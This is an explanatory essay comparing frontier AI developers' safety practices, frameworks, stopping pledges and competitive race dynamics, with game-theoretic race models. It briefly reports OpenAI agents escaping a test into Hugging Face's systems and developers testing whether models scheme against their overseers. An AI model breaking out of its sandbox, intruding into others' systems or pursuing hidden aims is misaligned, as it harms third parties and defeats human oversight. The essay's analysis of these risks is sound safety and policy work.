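# Whether frontier AI developers differ substantively in their safety practices

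## What AI developers do for safety, and what it means to differ

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most of these companies take some precautions against the harm their models could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or escaping the control of the people who run them. These precautions vary by company, and many people in the field, including some of the companies, conclude that certain developers act more responsibly than others. Critics reply that the differences are slight, that competition eliminates them, or that a careful company makes a dangerous industry look respectable. Much of the disagreement is about what developers do and what would count as a difference.

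### The companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. Five of the companies are American. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, makes Muse, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. Three are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models). The ninth, Mistral, is French.

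The companies differ in how close they are to the frontier. The institute chose them by their place on a public leaderboard in April 2026, their continued investment, and their region, because it wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition. These differences complicate any comparison, because a developer whose models cannot yet do much damage may need fewer safeguards. New models also come out faster than the institute can grade them. *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of Zvi's newsletter, listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, all released after the institute stopped collecting evidence in June.

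### The kinds of safety practice

A safety practice is something a developer does, rather than says, to reduce harm from its models. Developers usually start by testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could write a working cyberattack, guide a novice through making a pathogen, or carry out AI research without help. Ordinary models refuse many such requests, which would hide what they can do, so the leading developers also test "helpful-only" variants that don't tend to refuse, and give them software tools to bring out their best performance. Anthropic, for example, tests whether its models can do AI research on their own and whether they scheme, meaning they pursue aims they hide from the people in charge. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought these tests were strong. A more direct method is the human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures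 how much a model adds to people's ability to do harm. None of the nine companies ran one on the flagship models in the index.

To guard against misuse, a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor for suspicious patterns of use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards of this kind because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Developers often have to make decisions under this kind of uncertainty.

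These measures don't help much if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Google DeepMind's published safety policy matches dangerous capabilities to security levels based on work by RAND, an American research institute. The Future of Life Institute does not try to assess how well companies actually guard their weights, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on that security. Theft is not a concern for open-weight models, since their developers let anyone download them.

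Developers also use their own models, often before anyone else does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that, in response, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Before the incident, oversight of internal use had attracted much less attention than oversight of public release. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use.

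Someone must also have the authority to stop a release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but the company's leadership can overrule the advisory group. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in autumn 2026 because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

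Disclosure is the safety practice most visible to outsiders. Developers usually report their tests and safeguards in a system card (some call it a "model card"), which they publish with the model. A missing card can be as informative as a full one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a card, although the company had committed to sharing evaluation results.

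Of the nine developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, which sets out how employees can report a problem and what protects them from retaliation. Meta described its policy in a survey for the Future of Life Institute, and the policy looked reasonable. The reviewers were less impressed that Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticise the company.

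### Frameworks, thresholds and stopping pledges

A safety framework combines several of these practices in a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Such frameworks spread after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies promised to write them, and Stelling and colleagues found twelve to assess. Of the nine developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have one. Mistral and Z.ai (then Zhipu) made the promise in Seoul but have not kept it, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise.

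The core of a framework is a rule that when a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards. Stelling and colleagues describe an ideal form in which both risk and controls are measured, and once the risk passes a set value, the controls must reach a set value too. Under a hypothetical rule of this kind, if a model could take a novice through most of the steps of making a known pathogen, its filters would have to block 99 in 100 attempts to get that help. The developer should be able to explain why 99 is enough. Real frameworks seldom come close to this and tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching numbers to them.

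A stopping pledge is a promise to halt training or release if safeguards are inadequate, for example if the filters block only 80. It is the part of a framework that would cost a developer most to honour. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A framework states what a developer intends to do, which may differ from what it does in practice. A company can also do a good deal for safety without a framework, and Chinese developers are the obvious example. Chinese rules require security assessments before a service launches, filings about algorithms, and labels on AI-generated content, and companies that do not comply face fines or suspension. The institute therefore warns that Chinese companies may make few voluntary promises partly because of what their regulators expect of them. This caution is fair but limited,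 because no binding national rule in China yet deals explicitly with the catastrophic risks that the frameworks cover.

### Substantive and presentational differences

A substantive difference between two developers is a difference in what they do that changes the expected harm. Expected harm is a sum over the bad outcomes a model might lead to, each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity:

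expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

On this definition, a practice matters if it lowers the probability or severity of a harm. A presentational difference is a difference in what developers publish, promise or emphasise that changes neither their conduct nor the expected harm.

Some differences in safety practice do not change the expected harm. Suppose one developer spends ten times as much on testing as another, but the results never alter what it releases. The two developers behave differently, but the expected harm is the same. This matters in practice because the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connected a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. Tests at such a company can produce knowledge, but they improve safety only if the company decides to act on the results.

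A company might guard its weights well, test its models rigorously, and delay releases when the tests go badly, yet publish almost nothing about any of this. It would differ substantively from a careless rival, whether or not anyone could see the difference, but most published comparisons would rank it low. Stelling and colleagues say this is true of their own scores, which are based only on companies' frameworks, and defend the choice by arguing that developers should document these practices publicly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

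Publishing test methods may lower the expected harm, however, because outsiders can find mistakes in them and rivals can copy what works. Disclosure is therefore a safety practice if others can use what the company discloses; otherwise it is only presentation. The quiet company does well on every safety practice except useful disclosure.

Outsiders have other ways of learning what happens inside AI companies, but these are recent and the developers control most of them. The journalist Kumari reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still stays within the companies (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). The same month, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to unfinished versions of its models, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement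 with four firms*. Evaluators with such access could notice good and bad practices that a company had not written up.

The opposite case is a company that publishes a lot about safety but does the same as its rivals. It has a long framework, polished system cards and a chief executive who often talks about catastrophe, but its tests, filters and release decisions match everyone else's, so it differs only in presentation. If the company uses the documents to pass off ordinary or ineffective measures as serious safety work, that is safetywashing. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers made roughly this complaint about the industry, saying that companies market their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Public scoring may make the problem worse, because a developer can gain a good reputation with strong promises. Stelling and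 colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that promise in detail and follow through badly.

This verdict can also change over time. A promise that changes nothing when published can become a constraint later, if employees, customers or a court hold the company to it. California's law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. The sensible way to apply the distinction is to ask what the developer would have done differently, as of a given date, without the document. The company just described would so far have done nothing differently.

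### Three questions that people run together

The claim that one developer is "safer" than another can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The most modest claim is that practices differ. Documents, inspections and staff testimony can at least partly settle it. Anyone can check, without a theory of AI risk, that Anthropic and OpenAI publish whistleblowing policies and Mistral does not.

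A stronger claim is that the differences reduce the harm from that developer's own models, which requires evidence about the models and their effects. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that independent tests found large gaps in how different developers' models behave as agents. This evidence is relevant but not conclusive, because how a model behaves in a test is only a proxy for the harm it does in the world, and the gaps may have causes other than the developers' safety work.

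The boldest claim is that the more careful developer's existence reduces total harm. Assessing it requires comparing the actual world with one where that developer does not exist and its rivals may behave differently.

A developer's safer practices can reduce the harm from its own models even though its presence in the market increases total harm. Suppose a single careless developer causes 10 units of expected harm a year, and a careful developer then enters the market. With its rival's habits, the careful developer would cause 8 units, but it tests thoroughly and filters well, so it causes 4. The careless developer, afraid of losing customers, cuts its testing from three months to three weeks, and its own harm rises from 10 units to 13. The total is now 17 units, compared with 10 if the careful developer had never existed.

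The last answer depends on the assumptions. If the careless developer had copied the newcomer's filters and cut its own harm to 5, the total would have been 9, and the careful developer would have done some good by existing. Or suppose the careful developer's founders would otherwise have joined the careless one and made its models far more powerful, so that it caused 20 units of harm by itself. Then even a total of 17 is an improvement. The careful developer behaves the same way in every version, so inspecting its practices cannot answer the question about total harm.

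Developers are aware of the pressure in the example. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it later cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, under which developers could be cautious without losing ground to rivals. A company has an interest in saying that its caution puts it at a disadvantage. But if the disadvantage is real, a developer that slows down alone may reduce the harm from its own models and lose part of the market to a rival that has not slowed down.

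## The case that developers differ in ways that matter

People who think a careful developer makes the world safer usually argue from what would happen without it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not a careful company helps to build it.
2. A careful developer takes precautions that other developers would skip.
3. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, influence policy and set norms for the industry, and an outsider can do much less of this.
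4. These benefits outweigh the harm the company does by making the competition faster and fiercer.

If all four premises are true, the careful company lowers the total expected harm by existing. Supporters don't always state the premise about competition, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The more modest claim that the company's own models do less harm depends only on the premise about precautions. A hospital choosing between two models has to consider only this claim.

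### Anthropic's founding rationale

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, and that this alone wouldn't give the models good values. That would also take work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, adds that the founders thought OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. Daniela Amodei said of the departure at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that "we were running towards something versus running away from something". But the published summary of her brother's June 2026 interview with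 Bloomberg, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), includes distrust and dishonesty among his reasons for leaving.

The testimony about why the group left OpenAI comes from the founders of a competitor. If they left over research priorities, OpenAI could have closed the gap by hiring more safety researchers, but if they left because they didn't trust the leadership, the companies differ in who makes the decisions, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

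Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains most fully why people worried about AI would start a company that builds it. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need the largest models because the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and because some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself to follow written principles. Anthropic also argued that researchers have to learn how each method changes as models grow. It expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people working with them could prove it. It thought that access to another company's model through a public interface wouldn't be enough, because researchers need to retrain the model and examine its internal workings.

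This part of the case is weaker now than it was in 2023. OpenAI recently agreed to let four outside evaluators, who don't build frontier models themselves, study unfinished ones. But they need OpenAI's permission to do this, while a developer can study its own models without asking anyone.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety-minded research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said it generally wouldn't publish work on making models more capable. It said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before selling it. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety.

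Anthropic has argued that how much good a careful developer can do depends on how hard AI safety is. If it is easy, catastrophe is unlikely anyway and a careful developer matters less. If it is hard but achievable, a developer that finds and spreads safe methods could prevent catastrophe. If it is close to impossible, the developer's job is to prove this and raise the alarm, so that the world stops building dangerous systems.

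The worst case is awkward for a company that sells AI. Anthropic pointed out that it might look like the best case until very powerful systems exist, so a developer could see good test results right up to the disaster. Anthropic concluded that it should act as though the worst case were possible until it had enough evidence against it, but it didn't specify what evidence would make it stop.

Anthropic is now making the same bet with far more money. In October 2026, it published a prospectus for a planned public share sale. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* describes the company's central paradox, that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. Anthropic claims a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A sceptical column, L.A. Times'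 *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose", alongside a warning that Anthropic cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Neither the claims nor the warnings are strong evidence, because a company writes a prospectus to attract investors and protect itself from lawsuits. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, made the more unusual complaint that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He seems to think the company is more careful than it wants investors to believe.

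### The race to the top

In *Anthropic*, his published notes on *Core views*, Matuschak objected that Anthropic had ignored the pressure on its founders, funders and staff to go faster. He also asked why other developers would take any notice of its safety work.

Dario Amodei argues that developers can push one another to act responsibly, which he calls a race to the top. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he gives the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He says Anthropic set up an interpretability team early, when the work had no commercial use, and published its results. The team attracted recruits, and Amodei told them to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down. Those companies soon had interpretability teams too, he says, some because they found the work inspiring and others because they didn't want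 to look less responsible than Anthropic. Anthropic then lost its advantage and had to find something new to lead on. Amodei hopes to "bid up the importance of doing the right thing", which he says any company can do. He told Fortune (2025) that Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy for the same reason, to set an example for others.

This mechanism depends partly on reputation, which is a weakness. A rival that only wants to look responsible has a reason to copy what outsiders can see and skip anything burdensome. It might, for instance, publish a framework whose thresholds would never delay a release. Interpretability is a favourable example for Amodei because it is hard to fake. If a rival hires the researchers and publishes their results, others can use the work whatever the rival's motive. How often rivals have copied the substance of safety practices is an empirical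 question.

Amodei's reply to the pressure to go faster is that safety sells. He told Kahn that businesses value trust and reliability, and that selling to them gives Anthropic better incentives than selling to consumers, because consumer companies tend to rely on advertising and so profit from addictive products. This is plausible for some kinds of safety. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak its secrets, but it has less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, since the harm would fall mostly on other people. For that kind of safety, the company has to rely more on its own values, which Amodei has said is hard. According to Fortune (2026), he said in February 2026 that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible."

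### Supporters with a darker view

Some people have gone to work on safety at Anthropic while believing that advanced AI has at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future. They think no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, and that a wiser world would forbid every company from trying.

They think the industry would be worse without Anthropic. A frontier company can publish alignment research on the newest models, show the public how those models misbehave, and support rules that would slow every developer down, and they think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do these things. But the comparison also has to account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing otherwise, which nobody knows.

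This is probably the best form of the argument, because it doesn't depend on the company being safe in absolute terms. It is also compatible with wanting a worldwide halt. It is weaker in that many of the good actions on the list would cost money, and its own supporters are wary of expecting Anthropic to do anything that would seriously damage its business. Taking a job there isn't a clear endorsement either, because a person can do useful safety work inside a company that does harm overall. Some supporters say they would consider joining even if they thought this of Anthropic.

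Some outside researchers also rate Anthropic's policies and governance above those of its rivals, but complain that it let people believe it would pause if its safeguards fell short, when it could simply rewrite the rule. They add that if Anthropic is the more responsible developer, it is probably better that it doesn't pause alone. These views are consistent, but they have the odd implication that people who trust Anthropic more should be less eager for it to keep a pledge to pause.

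### How other developers make the case

OpenAI made much the same argument before Anthropic existed. It wrote in its 2018 charter that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effect on society. Since then OpenAI has strongly emphasized gradual deployment, which it defended in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It expects AI to improve in a series of steps rather than one decisive jump, so developers can learn from how people use each system to make the next one safer. Early release also gives society time to adapt while the systems are still fairly weak.

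Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what responsible conduct looked like in 2022. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, just before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic delayed the first Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. By OpenAI's reasoning, releasing ChatGPT let people learn about the technology while the stakes were low. Which company was right depends on what early release teaches. Early release shows developers how people misuse a chatbot, so they can fix the problem. It helps less with failures that happen before release, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026, and not at all with a failure too large to recover from.

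Google DeepMind has a long record of safety research. Its researchers published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for unsafe behaviour, in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at the company set out a plan for dealing with both people who misuse models and models that act against their developers' wishes. They propose training a model to behave well, and monitoring and restricting it in case the training fails. The company also tests for a broad range of dangers. In 2025 it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, the same year that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Like OpenAI, Shah and colleagues assume that abilities won't leap suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow steadily. If that is wrong, tests on today's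 models are a poor guide to the next ones.

Other developers define responsibility in ways that conflict with this. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open-weight models are safer because more people can inspect them and no single company controls them. The forum commenter kouteiheika has made a related complaint about Anthropic, arguing that the real danger is the rich and powerful keeping the technology to themselves. Musk has said that xAI's approach to safety is to build a model that seeks the truth above all. Nearly every developer can describe its own approach as the responsible one, so these accounts are mainly useful for working out what each company should be doing if it means what it says.

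### Would it be built anyway?

All of this depends heavily on the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless. The claim is more plausible if it allows for some delay. Hardly anyone thinks Anthropic's disappearance would permanently prevent powerful AI, but it might delay it, and a few years could matter a great deal if safety researchers used them well.

Suppose that without the careful company there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that each extra year of preparation removes one percentage point. The company's research and influence remove 3 points, but the competition it adds brings powerful AI forward by some number of years. If it comes two years sooner, the risk is 20 − 3 + 2 = 19%, and the company has helped. If it comes four years sooner, the risk is 21%, and the company has done harm. In general the careful company is worth having only if

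b > r × t

where b is the risk it removes, r is the risk that a year of preparation removes, and t is the number of years by which it brings powerful AI forward. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. But "it will be built anyway" settles the matter only if t is close to zero.

The founders' history suggests that t can be larger than that. Dario Amodei helped formulate the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power, data and size, and Kahn writes that Amodei in many ways helped create the present race. Anthropic also credits members of its founding team with leading the work on GPT-3, an early large language model. If so few people could affect the field this much, its timetable wasn't fixed. Amodei's account of the delayed Claude also suggests this, because declining to start a race makes sense only if it might otherwise start later. But ChatGPT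 soon started one, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by months at most. And once developers everywhere know about scaling laws, resigning doesn't take that knowledge away from them.

Critics reply that each developer that enters the field makes it more likely that others will build powerful AI anyway. If five companies could build it, each might carry on because the other four will. Each may be right that withdrawing alone would change little, but if all five withdrew together, they might delay the technology by many years. Each new entrant also attracts investors, trains engineers and gives the others another rival to fear. Some critics add a moral objection that if several people are planning a murder, none of them is justified in committing it just because he would do it more gently. Defenders answer that murder is a bad comparison because a careful developer might prevent the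 harm altogether. They prefer to compare such a developer to a country that keeps its nuclear weapons while its enemies have theirs, but still wants everyone to disarm.

Besides removing one competitor, withdrawal might influence people outside the company. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars shut down because it feared causing human extinction, the public and its rivals' employees might take the danger more seriously, or they might just as easily laugh at it and carry on. A supporter of the careful company has to bet that its influence inside the industry is worth more than the effect of its leaving, and neither side can test this in advance.

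Defenders reasonably answer the example of the five companies by saying that some developers would go ahead whatever the others did. That excuses taking part only while no agreement is possible, so a company that relies on this answer should want an agreement and be ready to give something up to get one. Zvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also reads its core business plan as using AI to improve AI. Anthropic says it must achieve this or lose to its rivals, so the reasoning that once justified joining the frontier is now a reason to automate AI research.

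### What the view predicts

If the view is right, a careful developer's models should cause less harm than equally capable models from its rivals, both in independent tests and in use. The developer should take precautions before a law, a scandal or a large customer forces it to, and some of them should cost it money or reduce its market share. Rivals should adopt the practices that reduce harm, and do so soon enough to matter. The developer should also support laws that bind it, including laws that take away an advantage it already has.

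If the premise about competition is right, rivals will not cut their testing or bring releases forward in response to the careful developer's launches. This prediction is harder to check because companies rarely explain their release dates honestly. The best evidence would come from court records, internal messages and former staff.

How a developer responds to bad news about its own models should reveal the most about its safety practices. A careful developer that finds it cannot reliably control its next model should hold the model back and publish what it found, even if a rival is about to overtake it. By that standard, OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra counts in its favour, although Anthropic has the stronger reputation for caution.

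## The case that the differences are small or do not matter

People who doubt that it matters which company is more careful usually make one or both of two arguments. The convergence argument is that restraint puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, so those that stay at the frontier come to behave alike, whatever their founders intended. The insufficiency argument is that developers do differ, but they all fall so far short of what the danger requires that their ranking hardly matters. Critics often make both arguments together, but either could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

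### How money and rivals could make developers alike

The convergence argument starts from the cost of computing power. Training the most capable models takes so much of it that a developer needs either a very rich parent company or investors and cloud providers willing to spend billions. An investor or cloud provider that suspected a developer was willing to shelve a finished model for altruistic reasons would do better to back another developer. So a company that wants to study frontier models and influence policy must first be a good investment.

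Critics often cite the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire him and his colleagues, and within days the board took him back. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without staff or computing power.

Competition could erase differences in safety practices among frontier developers. A careful company might drop its precautions one by one to keep up. Or it might keep them, fall behind, and stop being a frontier developer, in which case its founders' values would no longer affect the most dangerous models.

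Neither process eliminates safety work that customers will pay for. The argument applies only to precautions that cost a company more than it would lose by skipping them, such as a long release delay. Companies can keep differing on inexpensive practices, such as whistleblowing policies, without being put at a competitive disadvantage, so those differences are weak evidence against convergence.

In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that Dario Amodei "isn't all that different" from Altman. He says both men keep promising human-level AI soon and quietly moving the date, and both warn that their technology could ruin society while raising money to build it faster. Both companies trained their models on copyrighted work, which in Anthropic's case included some of Marcus's own books. He also objects to the American military's use of Claude to choose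 targets and to Anthropic's retreat from its main safety pledge. But he says he would pick Amodei over Altman if he had to, and he praises Amodei's stand against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Much of this list concerns honesty and copyright. Two chief executives can exaggerate equally while one runs better tests and guards his models more closely, so Marcus makes a better case about character than about safety practices. He comes closest to arguing that the companies are converging when he writes that Anthropic is "speedrunning Altman's fall from grace", which implies that they started out different.

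Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thinks Anthropic had less to lose. She says it has always focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm that AI does now, including ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal Mexican government data. In her view, Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" because it no longer helps the business. Her criticism suggests that a company can lead on preventing biological weapons and be average on preventing fraud. But cases of misuse at one company can't establish that it is no better than the others without comparable figures for their models.

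### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition could overcome good intentions, a process none of these critics explains exactly. In the model, every team wants to avoid disaster, but all of them take risks anyway.

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

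A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is small, a team can overtake a more skilled rival just by taking more risks.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

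se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With μ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
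| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger here. The two hostile teams in the top row would prefer to cooperate. Each has an even chance of winning, and an even chance of disaster if it wins, so its expected value is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would get 0.5, but a team that did so alone would give its rival an advantage.

Later research supports parts of this account. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) tested the mechanism on people rather than in a mathematical model. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their appetite for risk could not by itself explain their unsafe choices; early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also helped explain them. This is some evidence that cautious people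 become less cautious in a race, although participants in an experiment have no regulator, reputation or worried staff to think about. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

### When rivals stay different, or become careful together

The teams in the table choose the same level of safety largely because Armstrong and colleagues gave them all the same enmity, information and odds of being capable. A model can test how much competition by itself makes teams converge only if the teams start out different.

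With μ = 1 again, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would each choose a safety of 1, and two with an enmity of 1 would each choose 0.5. When one team of each kind races the other, the milder team chooses about 0.78 in equilibrium and the hostile one about 0.68, so competition removes roughly four-fifths of the difference between them. The milder team wins only about 40% of the time, which means the less careful team is more likely to build the AI. Still, the chance of disaster is about 28%, compared with 50% when both teams are hostile, partly because the hostile team takes more care when its rival is less reckless. On these assumptions, competition makes developers much more alike, but the initial difference in their motives still matters a good deal.

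A large lead also leaves room for care. Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by at least Δ. Armstrong and colleagues show that this stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety is

s = Δ/e

or 1, if Δ is larger than e. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can afford a safety of only 0.1, while one that is 0.6 ahead can afford 0.6. Halving the enmity doubles the safety that a given lead allows, up to the maximum. Several developers now release competing models within months of one another, so the leads are probably small.

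Each team in this model makes one choice and can't respond to what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Both firms care only about profit. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

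Such firms don't always race. Suppose that racing together would raise their profits by 20% a year, while keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 10%. If racing also brings a steady risk of disaster above 10% a year, the risk outweighs the extra profit, and both firms are better off holding back together. Each may still be tempted to race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, either racing or restraint is possible when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. Rivalry could therefore lead all developers to be careful, which would make their safety practices similar.

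This requires firms to know what their rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about openness. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that is only just ahead knows it can't take precautions without losing its lead. The results differ because firms can respond to each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Armstrong and colleagues'. Real developers can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point, although it has only two firms and assumes that a disaster would hurt both.

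If competitive pressure makes developers' practices converge, burdensome precautions should disappear first where the race is closest, and a developer should be more careful when it has a comfortable lead. If the pressure comes mainly from investors, Google and Meta should be able to show more restraint than Anthropic and OpenAI, because they can pay for AI out of other profits. Their pledges don't fit this prediction. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), a researcher at the Future of Life Institute said that Google DeepMind and Meta had entirely dropped their promises to pause, while Anthropic and OpenAI had made theirs conditional. Rivals may influence developers more than investors do, or a parent company may want returns as much as any investor does.

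### When every developer falls short

The Future of Life Institute publishes a ranking of AI developers, which implies that they differ. But its chair, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, told Krishan that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff" and that none has a convincing plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligence. The institute gave no company more than a D+ for its work on this problem, and its report called the efforts of all nine "entirely inadequate", according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*.

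Tegmark concludes that governments must impose binding standards on every developer. He has some sympathy for people who work at the companies, because a company that stopped alone would lose out to its competitors, but less for the companies' lobbying. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and continue to oppose binding rules. His institute campaigns for such rules, so his pessimism is less surprising, and easier to dismiss, than pessimism from people inside the companies.

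On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a series of posts. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon saw a difference between the two companies. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes him as calling this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should be making. In the race model, a belief of this kind makes a team less careful, because the less it trusts its rivals to build AI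 safely or use it well, the more it gains by beating them and the more risk it will accept to do so.

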